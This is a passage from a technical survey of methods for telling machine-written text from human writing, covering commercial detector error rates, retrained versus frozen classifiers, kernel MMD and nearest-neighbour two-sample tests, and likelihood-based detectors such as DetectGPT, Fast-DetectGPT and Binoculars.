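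- Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one. Pangram was the only one that could keep its false-positive rate to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. All three commercial products were less accurate on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth's *Digital inkpot*, a summary of the audit.
- Karr and colleagues found that neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015.
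- Nakajima and Mizuno sent Pangram 5,000 human abstracts, and it flagged one.
- Epoch AI found no false positives from either product in 495 human passages from before 2022.

Zero out of 306 is compatible with a true rate of almost 1%, so the strongest evidence is the sample of 5,000, which puts Pangram's rate on such abstracts below about 0.11%. These rates may not hold for every group of writers, and they depend on which verdicts count as a flag. GPTZero and Pangram can both label a text as partly machine-written. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's false-positive rate rose tenfold when the researchers counted these "mixed" verdicts and less confident verdicts as flags. Pangram's rate also rose a lot when they counted mixed verdicts.

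The detectors' failures to catch machine text vary much more. Epoch AI had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write passages of about 500 words from a basic prompt, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog. In a second condition, each model saw five passages by a particular author and had to write something new in the same style. Epoch AI ran the versions of three detectors that were available in June 2026:

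| Detector | Human passages flagged | Basic passages missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 | 25 of 99 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 24 of 99 |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 | 29 of 99 |

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) likewise reports that Pangram and GPTZero caught every text its researchers generated with recent models. A detector that almost never errs implies a TV close to 1, so plainly prompted models are still very far from the human writers in these collections. Imitation brings them a little closer, but a detector that catches 90% of the imitations and flags no human passages still implies a TV of about 0.9.

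Nakajima and Mizuno tested the same version of Pangram as Epoch AI and got very different results. It missed 6.5% of the abstracts rewritten by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those rewritten by Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta that was the newest in the study. They counted a text as missed only if Pangram called it fully human, a more lenient standard than Epoch AI's. The results probably differed because the abstracts were shorter, at no more than about 250 words, and because a person had supplied their content. Karr and colleagues found a similar effect when they varied how much human text the model received. Among the abstracts from 2013 to 2015, Pangram missed 2.6% of those a model wrote from the article and 35.6% of those where the model only revised the existing abstract. GPTZero missed 15.7% and 62.4%, respectively. After a commercial tool for disguising machine text reworked the abstracts,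 both detectors missed at least 96%.

Outside controlled tests, nobody knows for certain which texts are AI-written, and agreement between detectors is a poor substitute for knowing. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram's labels for 1,000 newspaper articles with GPTZero's. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, and in 108 of these Pangram labeled the article AI and GPTZero labeled it human. The comparison can't show whether Pangram was wrongly flagging human articles or GPTZero was missing AI-written ones.

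### Frozen detectors and fresh classifiers

A commercial detector is frozen between updates, so it may have to judge text from a model that did not exist when the company trained it. Nakajima and Mizuno measured the effect with 23 model versions that OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba released between June 2023 and August 2026. They gave every classifier the same design and number of training texts, and set its threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts. Classifiers trained on rewrites by the version they were judging caught a median of 99.9% of its rewrites across versions. A classifier trained on GPT-4's rewrites and never updated caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onward.

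The old classifier failed on the newer models because it had learned what separates GPT-4 from people, and the newer models differ from people in other ways. Its failure doesn't show that GPT-5 writes almost like a person. Classifiers trained on the three GPT-5.6 versions also failed on GPT-4, catching at most 0.2% of its rewrites, which is less than the 1% of human abstracts they flagged. If such failures measured closeness to human writing, each model would count as nearly human even though a classifier trained on its own writing detects it easily.

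A detector's age was a poor guide to whether it would fail. Nakajima and Mizuno trained classifiers on all of a company's earlier model versions, and in 18 of 20 cases these caught more than 85% of the next version's rewrites. The exceptions were GPT-5, at 26.6%, and Muse-Glimmer, at 3.8%, the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from that of their nearest predecessors. Across all pairs of versions, the more two models' word frequencies differed, the worse a classifier trained on one did on the other.

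Frozen detectors can transfer well to other models. In tests by Baidya and colleagues, a classifier trained on ChatGPT's answers kept an AUROC of at least 0.976 on answers by five other models to the same kind of questions. Those models were all small and open, so the result doesn't show whether detectors would transfer as well to a new generation of large models.

The results for Muse-Glimmer show how much the choice of classifier matters for measuring distance. Pangram caught about 20% of its rewrites with almost no false positives, which implies a TV of at least 0.20. A fresh classifier, trained on Muse-Glimmer's own rewrites, caught 97.4% at a false-positive rate of 1%, which implies a TV of at least 0.96. Both bounds are valid, but Pangram's is so loose that it could make the model seem close to human. Pangram retired the tested version on September 30, 2026, and a later one may well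 catch more without any change in how Muse-Glimmer writes.

A classifier is a two-sample test of a model, in Lopez-Paz and Oquab's sense, only if it is trained on that model's text. A frozen detector that succeeds on a new model still proves that the model's text differs from human writing, but its failure is only weak evidence that the two are the same.

Including some of the new model's texts in a general training set may not be enough either. Nakajima and Mizuno trained one classifier on a mixture of all 23 versions, and it still missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. When they instead ran all 23 specialized classifiers and flagged an abstract if any of them did, they caught 98.6% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, because the classifiers' false positives only partly overlapped.

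A fair comparison of how far two models are from human writing therefore needs a separate classifier for each, trained with the same human texts and the same number of examples. Even then, the comparison can fail to rank the models because both classifiers may be close to 100% accurate, as nearly all of the newly trained ones were in the PNAS data. Shorter texts would leave more room for the scores to differ.

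## Kernel tests on collections of text

A classifier needs texts to train on, which is a problem when researchers have only a few dozen human texts. Kernel tests can compare two collections without training. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two texts are.

To calculate the score, researchers usually turn each text into an embedding first. This is a list of numbers, often a thousand or so, that a neural network called an encoder computes from the text. Many encoders give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. The most common kernel for comparing two embeddings is the Gaussian kernel:

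k(x, y) = e^(−d²/(2σ²))

Here d is the distance between the embeddings of texts x and y, and σ is a number called the bandwidth. Identical embeddings score 1, embeddings one bandwidth apart score 0.61, and embeddings three bandwidths apart score 0.01. Researchers often set σ to the median distance between all pairs of texts in the two collections combined.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity of texts within each collection with the similarity of texts from different collections. If h and h′ are two random human texts, and m and m′ are two random machine texts, then

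MMD² = average k(h, h′) + average k(m, m′) − 2 × average k(h, m)

Suppose the average similarity is 0.8 between two human texts, 0.9 between two machine texts and 0.3 between a human text and a machine text. The squared MMD is 0.8 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.1. If human and machine texts had the same distribution, all three averages would be equal and the result would be 0. The 0.3 alone doesn't show that the distributions differ, because two human essays on unrelated topics might be no more similar than that.

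To estimate MMD from samples, researchers average the similarities over all pairs of texts. They leave out pairs that match a text with itself, which always score 1 and would inflate the similarity within each collection. The estimate is then right on average, though it can be slightly negative when the collections are alike.

MMD can also be defined as the largest difference between a function's average values on the two distributions, where the kernel determines which functions are allowed. This is why it is called the maximum mean discrepancy. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, note that total variation distance (TV) belongs to the same family of measures. TV allows every yes-or-no question about a text, whereas a Gaussian kernel allows only smooth functions, which give similar values to similar embeddings. The true MMD with a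 Gaussian kernel is still zero only if the two distributions of embeddings are identical, but it can be tiny when they differ in ways that barely change the averages of smooth functions.

### The permutation test

An MMD estimate above zero could be due to chance. A permutation test checks this by shuffling the labels "human" and "machine" and recalculating MMD. If both collections came from the same distribution, the real labels would be no more likely than shuffled ones to give a large value.

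Take four human and four machine texts, and suppose that every pair has exactly the similarity from the example. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight texts to label as human:

| Human texts labelled as machine-written | Number of labellings | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 4 | 2 | 1.10 |
| 1 or 3 | 32 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 36 | −0.18 |

Only the real labelling and its mirror image reach 1.1, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

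With larger collections there are far too many labellings to try, so researchers use a random selection. An example in *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) uses 2,000 of them for two samples of 70 points each. The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of shuffles with an MMD² at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

With 2,000 shuffles, the p-value can't go below about 0.0005. The standard test needs shuffling because its chance variation depends on the kernel and the texts, whereas the variation in a guessing classifier's accuracy depends only on the number of test texts. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) describes a version that avoids shuffling and runs hundreds of times faster, but loses about a √2 factor in power.

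The kernel test uses all eight texts, while a classifier test would have to set some aside for training. With four left for testing, even a perfect score would give a p-value of 1/16, or about 0.06. This advantage depends on choosing the kernel without using the labels. The median distance between all the texts is a safe choice of bandwidth because shuffling the labels doesn't change it. Trying many bandwidths and reporting the smallest p-value would make the test invalid.

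### Reading the number

A squared MMD of 1.1 is hard to interpret. Its size depends on the kernel, so *Bellman Contraction under MMD* warns against comparing values from different kernels. MMD is close to 0 both when the bandwidth is very large, because every pair of texts scores close to 1, and when it is very small, because every pair of different texts scores close to 0. *DataPrep-Bench* (2026), which uses MMD to compare collections of text, therefore keeps one encoder and one bandwidth throughout each evaluation.

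MMD does give a lower bound on TV if the kernel's scores run from 0 to 1. The part that the two distributions share cancels out, which leaves the texts that people write more often than the machine and the texts that the machine writes more often than people. Each of these excesses has a total probability equal to TV. Similarities multiply two probabilities together, so the squared MMD is TV² times the squared MMD between the two excesses, which can't be more than 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. Therefore

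TV ≥ √(MMD²/2)

In the example, TV is at least √0.55, or about 0.74. This bound holds for the true MMD, so an MMD estimated from a handful of texts doesn't guarantee that TV is this large.

Another way to interpret the number is to compare it with the distance between two sets of human texts. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) measured that distance in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* by repeatedly drawing two separate sets from the same human corpus. They used counts of 67 grammatical features, which a linguist can inspect one by one, instead of embeddings. They compared seven open models with people on five kinds of writing, from news to transcribed conversation. In every case, the model's texts were further from the human texts than sets of human texts usually are from each other.

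### Learned kernels

A Gaussian kernel treats every direction in the embedding space alike. If most of the distance between two essays comes from their topics, a small but consistent difference in style will hardly change their similarity. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two distributions of nine clusters each. The clusters have the same centres, but they are round in one distribution and stretched in various directions in the other. A test with a Gaussian kernel needs many samples to tell the two distributions apart.

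Their solution is a "deep" kernel. A neural network transforms each example, a Gaussian kernel compares the results, and a second, simple kernel on the original examples keeps the network from erasing a difference completely. They train the network to maximize the squared MMD divided by the standard deviation of its estimate, because for large samples this ratio determines the power of the test. Maximizing MMD alone would not work, since multiplying the kernel by ten makes the squared MMD ten times larger without improving the test.

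Like a classifier, a learned kernel must be trained and tested on separate texts, so researchers run the permutation test only on texts held back from training. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) extends this approach to collections of different sizes, which is useful because machine texts are usually easier to get than human ones.

Liu and colleagues also proved that the classifier two-sample test is nearly a special case of a kernel test. The corresponding kernel scores a pair of texts ¼ when the classifier labels both as machine-written and 0 otherwise. The MMD with this kernel equals the distance of the classifier's accuracy from ½, so an accuracy of 55% is an MMD of 0.05. A classifier learns a complete rule for labelling texts from the training texts, whereas a deep kernel learns only how to measure similarity, which is then used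 to compare the test texts. In their experiments on artificial data, images and particle physics, deep kernels generally had more power than classifier tests.

### Machine texts from several models

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) applied deep kernels to machine text in *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy*. They found that training became unstable when the machine texts came from several models. Training increased the estimated MMD, as intended, but also sharply increased its variance.

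They traced the problem to the term for similarity among machine texts. Maximizing MMD pushes the kernel to treat all machine texts as alike, even though ChatGPT and GPT-2 write quite differently. The kernel applies whatever it learns from forcing these texts together to the human texts too, which makes the similarities among human texts fluctuate as well. Their method, MMD-MP, drops the machine–machine term during training and maximizes only

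average k(h, h′) − 2 × average k(h, m)

divided by its standard deviation. For the test itself they put the term back, because without it two identical distributions would give a negative value instead of zero.

Their main data came from HC3, a collection of answers to the same questions by people and by ChatGPT, to which they added answers from other models. They treated each sentence of a paragraph as one example and measured how often each test found a difference between human and machine text. In the last column, the training texts came from ChatGPT and two GPT-2 models, and the test texts came from GPT-J, which was not in the training set:

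| Test | ChatGPT | ChatGPT and two GPT-2 models | GPT-J, unseen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, accuracy | 60% | 25% | 8% |
| Classifier, average score | 88% | 56% | 30% |
| Gaussian kernel, tuned bandwidth | 27% | 20% | 8% |
| Deep kernel | 91% | 62% | 32% |
| MMD-MP | 92% | 80% | 60% |

MMD-MP was hardly better than an ordinary deep kernel when all the machine texts came from ChatGPT, so it offers little to a researcher comparing one model's writing with human writing. It helped much more with mixed sources and unfamiliar models. The two classifier rows show that the classifier test did worse when it used accuracy instead of the classifier's scores. The Gaussian kernel missed ChatGPT's writing 73% of the time, although the deep kernel's results show that this writing clearly differed from human writing.

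Zhang and colleagues also scored single sentences by their MMD from a set of human reference sentences. On ChatGPT's sentences, MMD-MP and a classifier built on the same network both had an AUROC of 0.96. On sentences from three models not in the training set, MMD-MP's AUROC was 0.03 to 0.04 higher than the classifier's. The models in the study are all several generations old, so the comparison between methods is more useful today than the detection rates.

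### Scoring text generators

Kernel tests can also show whether a model produces the same range of texts as people. *Open CDLM* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluates diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over many steps instead of writing one token after another. Researchers often score such models by how predictable their texts are to a second language model and how varied the words are within each text, but a model that always wrote the same good passage would do well on both measures.

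Jiang and colleagues propose Kernel Text Discrepancy (KTD), a squared MMD. They run each text through GPT-2-large, which computes 1,280 numbers for every token. They then summarize how these numbers vary across the text and combine the summary with the numbers for the last token. They set the kernel's bandwidth using a separate set of human texts and keep it the same for every model.

To test KTD, they damaged web texts in several ways and compared 1,024 of the results with 1,024 intact texts:

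| Collection | KTD |
|---|---|
| Other intact web texts | 0.000 |
| One passage copied 1,024 times | 1.020 |
| One article with different names and numbers each time | 0.939 |
| Texts that each repeat a passage | 0.246 |
| Unrelated passages stitched together | 0.043 |

The copied passage scored better than real web text on both of the older measures. KTD detected the repetition because the copies are far more similar to each other than real texts are.

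Jiang and colleagues then compared models trained on the same web texts. An ordinary model that writes token by token scored 0.017, and the diffusion models scored between 0.026 and 0.173. By the bound above, a score of 0.017 means the TV is at least about 0.09, but it could be much larger. For the copied passage, the bound is only 0.71, yet the real TV must be close to 1 because people would almost never write that exact passage.

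KTD is also poor at detecting rare faults. If a generator writes exactly like people 99% of the time and produces gibberish in the other 1%, its KTD is at most 2 × 0.01², or 0.0002. Jiang and colleagues add that an encoder that reads only the start of a text misses any later changes. Other encoders may discard punctuation or phrasing that would show a machine wrote the text, and no kernel can recover what the embedding has lost. A classifier that works directly on the words avoids this problem, but it may need many more training texts.

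### Counting nearest neighbours

A test can also check which texts are closest to each other instead of averaging similarities. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) pools the embeddings of both collections, finds the nearest neighbour of each reference text, and counts how many of these neighbours are also reference texts. With 250 human reference texts and 250 machine texts from the same distribution, the expected count is 250 × 249/499, or about 125. If the two collections formed separate clusters, the count would be 250. The test can also use several neighbours for each text.

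ASK-NN takes less computing than MMD, which needs the similarity of every pair of texts, and it could handle larger samples before running out of memory. Zakharov and colleagues tried it on scientific abstracts written by people and by GPT-4. Most of the tests they compared, including MMD, reliably detected the difference with moderate numbers of texts. But when they calculated ASK-NN's p-values with a formula, its false alarm rate strayed from the intended 5%, and they had to shuffle the labels to correct it.

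On artificial data, MMD was better at detecting a shift in the average, and ASK-NN was better at detecting a difference in spread. An older test that counts neighbours for both collections almost completely failed to detect the difference in spread. In a space with many dimensions, nearly every point's nearest neighbour belongs to the more compact collection. Nearly all of the compact collection's points therefore match their nearest neighbour's collection and nearly all of the other collection's points don't, so the total number of matches is about what chance would produce.

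ASK-NN avoided this in the simulations because the reference collection was the compact one. If the reference texts are more varied than the machine texts, as human texts often are, their nearest neighbours will tend to be machine texts and the count will fall below chance. The test rejects only when the count is high, so it could miss even a large difference in variety unless the researcher used the machine texts as the reference.

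## Detection from a language model's own probabilities

Classifier and kernel tests compare texts with other texts. A detector can instead use the probabilities that a language model gives to any text, including text written by people. These detectors are called zero-shot because they need no training on labelled examples. They run a language model, the scoring model, over a text and check how well it predicts each token. The scoring model can be the one that wrote the text (the source model), but if the developer doesn't publish that model's probabilities, researchers have to use a different one.

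### Log-likelihood and perplexity

The simplest score is the log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probabilities that the scoring model gives to a text's tokens. With the sign reversed, it is the text's average surprise. Perplexity expresses the same quantity as a number of choices:

perplexity = e^(average surprise)

In the earlier example, the words of "participants slept badly" and the end token had probabilities of 0.08, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.50. Their average surprise is 1.78 nats, so the perplexity is about 6. This means that each token was, on average, about as hard to predict as the roll of a fair six-sided die.

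The detector runs the scoring model once over a text and flags the text if its perplexity is low. But perplexity also depends on the kind of text and on the human writer. A contract full of stock phrases has low perplexity whoever wrote it, and people writing in a second language often choose predictable words. Later methods therefore estimate the perplexity expected for a particular text and compare its actual perplexity with that estimate.

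### Probability, rank and entropy

Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, presented a tool that helps readers to spot machine text with three measurements at each word:

- the probability that the scoring model gave to the word
- the word's rank among the model's predictions
- the entropy of the predictions, which is how uncertain they were before the word appeared

If a model's two most likely next words are "participants" at 8% and "women" at 6%, then "women" has rank 2. Gehrmann and colleagues' tool colours a word green if it ranks in the top 10, yellow in the top 100, red in the top 1,000 and purple otherwise. They reasoned that most text generators choose mainly from the most likely words, so machine text should be mostly green and yellow.

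"GLTR: Statistical Detection and Visualization of Generated Text" tests whether a language model's predictions can help distinguish machine text from human text. The machine texts were articles by GPT-2 and by a Washington Post program that reported sports and election results. The human texts were children's books, newspaper articles and scientific abstracts. A detector based on the average probability of a text's words had an AUROC of 0.71, and one based on the words' ranks among the model's predictions had 0.87. Human texts used words outside the top 100 predictions 2.4 times as often as machine texts. In a separate experiment, 35 students judged texts correctly 54% of the time unaided and 72% of the time when the words were coloured by rank.

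Entropy is a less dependable clue. Gehrmann and colleagues expected machine text to lead to confident, low-entropy predictions. Later researchers tested high entropy as the sign of machine text and got an AUROC of 0.57 on news by older models but 0.27 on texts by ChatGPT, which means that ChatGPT's texts usually had lower entropy than the human ones.

### DetectGPT

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compared each text with slightly altered versions of itself. Their hypothesis was that small rewrites usually make a model's own text less probable under that model, while rewrites of human text can make it more or less probable. The method has three steps:

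1. A model that fills in gaps replaces random two-word spans, covering about 15% of the text. It does this 100 times, starting from the original each time.
2. The scoring model computes the log-probability of the original and of every rewrite.
3. The detector subtracts the average for the rewrites from the value for the original and divides by the standard deviation of the rewrites' values.

For a text x, the difference in the last step is

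d(x) = log q(x) − average of log q(rewrite)

where q is the scoring model's distribution. Mitchell and colleagues interpret d as curvature. At the top of a hill, a step in any direction leads down. On an even slope, a step one way leads up and a step the opposite way leads down by the same amount, so the average change is zero. The average drop after small random steps therefore measures how sharply the ground curves downwards. They show that d approximates this for the log-probability function, if rewrites behave like small random steps in a space of meanings.

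On news articles, the average AUROC across five models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters was 0.97, compared with 0.83 for the log-probability alone. On Wikipedia passages it was 0.92 compared with 0.82, and on stories 0.97 compared with 0.95. The drawback is the amount of computation, since each text needs about 100 rewrites and 101 runs of the scoring model.

### Fast-DetectGPT

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, made the comparison one token at a time. They leave the preceding text as it is and consider which other tokens the model could have produced at that position. The scoring model has already computed the probabilities of all these alternatives, so the detector needs no rewrites:

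score = (log q(x) − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability that results from redrawing each token from the model's predictions at its position. The sum of the entropies of those predictions is −μ, so the numerator is the text's expected surprise minus its actual surprise. A high score suggests that a machine wrote the text. The method can also draw the replacement tokens from a second model, which requires one more model run.

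Bao and colleagues found that Fast-DetectGPT usually gave human texts scores around 0 and machine texts scores around 3. When the source model did the scoring, Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC on five older models was 0.99, compared with 0.96 for DetectGPT, and it took about 4 minutes instead of 22 hours. On text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, with two small open models supplying the probabilities, its AUROC was 0.96 and 0.91, compared with 0.82 and 0.62 for DetectGPT.

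### Binoculars

A detector usually has a text but not the prompt behind it. If someone asks a chatbot for a story about a capybara who studies the stars, the story will contain words that are unlikely without the prompt, and a detector that relies on perplexity may classify it as human-written. According to *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (2026), *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* addresses this "capybara problem".

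The method in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) uses two closely related models, an "observer" and a "performer":

score = (average surprise of the text's actual tokens) / (average surprise of the tokens that the performer predicts)

The detector uses the observer's probabilities to calculate the surprise in both the numerator and the denominator. The denominator, which is the logarithm of the cross-perplexity, weights the observer's surprise at each possible token by the probability that the performer gives to that token. An unusual subject tends to raise both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio varies less than the perplexity does. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text.

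The observer is often Falcon-7B, an open base model, and the performer is its instruction-tuned version. The method reportedly had an accuracy above 90% with a false-positive rate of 0.01% on news, stories and student essays. Confirming a rate that low takes tens of thousands of human texts.

| Detector | What it compares the text's surprise with | Cost per text |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | A fixed threshold | One run of one model |
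| DetectGPT | The surprise of about 100 rewrites | 100 rewrites and 101 runs of the scoring model |
| Fast-DetectGPT | The surprise expected at each position | One run of one or two models |
| Binoculars | The surprise of another model's predictions | One run of each of two models |

### Where the signal comes from

Suppose that a model with distribution q scores both its own texts and human texts, which have distribution p. The average surprise of its own texts is its entropy, H(q). The average surprise of human texts is the cross-entropy, H(p) + KL(p‖q). The gap between the two is

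gap = H(p) + KL(p‖q) − H(q)

Concentration on likely text is only part of the reason for a positive gap, though people often read the gap as a sign of it. The difference H(p) − H(q) is positive when the model's writing is less varied than people's. The gap also includes KL(p‖q), which is positive whenever the two distributions differ, even if the model's writing is as varied as people's.

Take a language with two words, where people use word 1 with probability 0.6 and word 2 with probability 0.4. The table gives the gap in nats per word for four models:

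| Model's probabilities | H(p) − H(q) | KL(p‖q) | Gap | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.173 | 0.105 | 0.277 | 0.20 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.20 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | −0.020 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.55, 0.45 | −0.015 | 0.005 | −0.010 | 0.05 |

The model at (0.8, 0.2) overuses the common word, and its gap is about 0.28. The model at (0.4, 0.6) is exactly as varied as people but uses the wrong word most often, and it still has a gap. The model at (0.5, 0.5) differs from people but has no gap, because its extra variety raises the surprise of its own texts by as much as the mismatch raises the surprise of human ones. The model at (0.55, 0.45) has a negative gap, so a detector that flags predictable texts would flag human texts more often than the model's.

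A zero gap therefore doesn't show that a model matches people. For the model at (0.5, 0.5), every text of a given length has the same probability, so a likelihood detector can't do better than guessing, however long the texts are. But a program that counts how often word 1 appears in 500-word texts would find it about 250 times in the model's texts and about 300 times in people's, giving an AUROC of 0.999.

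The likelihood score fails here because it uses only q, while the log-likelihood ratio also needs p, which a likelihood detector has no estimate of. With the ratio, the average scores of human and machine texts would differ whenever the distributions differ.

The later methods don't solve this problem. In the two-word language, DetectGPT's rewriting step replaces some words with words from a third distribution. The replacements are equally surprising on average in both kinds of text, so the difference between the human and machine scores comes from the words they replaced, and it is the same gap for each of those words. DetectGPT does remove variation between subjects, which can hide the gap in real texts. If the model at (0.5, 0.5) scores the text, DetectGPT's d and the numerator of Fast-DetectGPT's score are always zero. Binoculars' ratio is always 1 if that model is the observer.

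### The sign of the gap in real models

For real base models, the gap can be negative. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, gave base models with up to 72 billion parameters the openings of Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs. The models' continuations, generated by raw sampling, had a higher average surprise than the human ones. The difference was small at first and grew with length, as *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already reported for GPT-2. Cao and colleagues suggest that a model occasionally draws a rare token, which makes the following text harder to predict, and that these errors accumulate.

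Instruction tuning reverses the difference in perplexity between machine and human text. Cao and colleagues found that it lowers a model's entropy while raising the perplexity the model assigns to human text, and that the entropy of the largest tuned models is now too low to match human writing. Low perplexity is therefore not a general property of machine text.

Fast-DetectGPT's results suggest the same. When a program draws a token from a model's raw probabilities, the token's expected surprise is the entropy at that position, so if the same model does the scoring, the numerator should average zero for machine text. Human texts also score close to zero, so the average score would hardly separate the two. But *When Less is More* (Han, Xu and Cai, 2026) reports that the surprise of Falcon-7B's news articles was about 0.35 per token lower than Falcon-7B's own predictions implied. Raw sampling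 would not produce this gap, so the articles probably came from settings that cut off unlikely tokens.

Mitchell and colleagues say they sampled from raw probabilities, yet their machine texts were more predictable than the human ones. This is hard to reconcile with Cao and colleagues' results. The sampling software Mitchell and colleagues used may have removed some unlikely tokens by default.

### Collective and individual writing

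Bao and colleagues explain the signal differently. They argue that a language model imitates the collective writing of everyone in its training data and so tends to choose statistically likely words, while an individual chooses words to express a meaning.

Bao and colleagues' argument applies only to a model that blends different people's habits word by word. The distribution of human texts covers all writers, but each text comes from one of them. A model that matched this distribution would therefore keep to one person's habits throughout each text.

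Blending also doesn't make text more predictable by itself. In the two-word language, suppose that half of all people use word 1 90% of the time and the other half use it 30% of the time, so the average is still 60%. A model that always uses it 60% of the time matches the average but no individual person. In 100-word texts, people use the word about 90 or about 30 times and the model uses it about 60 times, so a detector that flags counts near 60 would be almost perfect. But the average surprise under the model's probabilities is 0.67 nats per word for both human and machine texts. Half of the human texts are more predictable than the model's and half are less predictable, so the likelihood detector has an AUROC of 0.5.

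The collective explanation can therefore account for a detectable difference, but lower perplexity must have another cause. Under raw sampling, a model that gives a word a probability of 8% uses it 8% of the time, so it does not favour likely words.

### Dependence on the scoring model

If a third model with distribution s does the scoring, the gap becomes the cross-entropy of human text under s minus the cross-entropy of machine text under s. It then compares the two kinds of text only by the probabilities s gives them, which can be misleading in either direction. In the two-word language, a scoring model at (0.5, 0.5) gives no gap for any source model, even the one at (0.8, 0.2). A scoring model at (0.6, 0.4) gives a gap of −0.04 for the source model at (0.5, 0.5), whose own probabilities can't show any gap.

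*DivScore* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that the AUROC of a likelihood detector rises with the difference between two KL divergences. The difference alone can't determine the AUROC, because the entropies matter too. When the model at (0.5, 0.5) scores its own text, the difference is 0.02, but the AUROC is 0.5, the same as for a model that matches people exactly.

Detection usually weakens when the scoring model is not the model that wrote the text. Han and colleagues tested Fast-DetectGPT on text from five older open models. Its average AUROC was 0.99 when each model scored its own text, but 0.85 when GPT-2-XL scored all of it. Discarding the half of the tokens where GPT-2-XL's predictions were most concentrated raised the AUROC of a slightly simplified version of Fast-DetectGPT from 0.85 to 0.93, whereas an ideal detector would never improve by discarding evidence.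 On text from GPT-4o, the same filtering lowered the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.84.

Researchers have since moved to newer scoring models. Fast-DetectGPT's code repository now recommends a pair from the Llama 3 family, and *SPADE* (2026) also uses pairs from Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.

### Results on recent models

The high scores of 2023 and 2024 have not carried over to newer models. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* compares detectors on news, Wikipedia passages and stories, with GPT-2 Large as the usual scoring model. The average AUROCs were:

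| Detector | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| DetectGPT | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Binoculars | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| SurpMark | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

SurpMark, the paper's own detector, uses the order of token surprises instead of their average. It sorts tokens into levels, from predictable to highly surprising, and counts how often one level follows another. It then checks whether these counts are closer to those from a reference collection of human text or one of machine text. Machine text tends to return to a very predictable token right after a surprising one.

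GPT-5-Chat is close to a real example of the zero gap. The paper reports that stronger models and people have almost the same overall distribution of token surprise, but that the pattern from one token to the next still differs. The likelihood score, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars did no better than guessing, while SurpMark reached an AUROC of 0.78, which implies a total variation distance of at least a third. The other detectors failed partly because the scoring model was old. Most of the detectors improved with a stronger one, especially on GPT-5-Chat's stories.

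Han and colleagues used GPT-2-XL to score texts by recent models. Their simplified version of Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.64 for Claude 4, 0.74 for DeepSeek-V4 and 0.82 for Gemini 2.5. These figures don't rank the models by their distance from human writing, because they also depend on how each model's writing differs from GPT-2-XL's.

Detection depends as much on the kind of text as on the model. In Chen and colleagues' tests on one collection of legal documents, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.98 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.38 for GPT-4o. Their detector, DivScore, uses a scoring model they trained on machine-written answers about the specialist field. It had an AUROC of 0.99 on the same GPT-4o documents, which implies a TV of about 0.85, so Binoculars' low score doesn't mean that GPT-4o writes legal text as people do.

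The largest test of recent models gave similar results. Nakajima and Mizuno also ran Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and two older public detectors on their 23 model versions' rewrites of PNAS abstracts. At a false-positive rate of 1%, each detector missed more than two-thirds of every version's rewrites, whereas the freshly trained classifiers had caught nearly all of them.

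## Which human writing the model is compared with

The same detector can do much better in one field than in another, even on text from the same models. Nakajima and Mizuno ran machine-rewritten PNAS abstracts through the detector Pangram, which missed 45% of those in the health sciences and 27% of those in the social sciences. A claim that a model's writing is "far from human writing" has no definite meaning unless we know who wrote the human texts, what kind of text they were writing, and what request they and the model were answering.

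### A family of human distributions

The formulas for total variation distance (TV) use a single distribution for human writing. Schnell replaces it with a family of distributions, because genre, subject, age, education, native language and editorial conventions affect how people write. There are many ways to group writers. For example, *BAID* (2025), a benchmark for bias in detectors, sorts student essays by the writer's race, gender and disability status, blog posts by age, and other texts by dialect, including African American English and Singaporean English.

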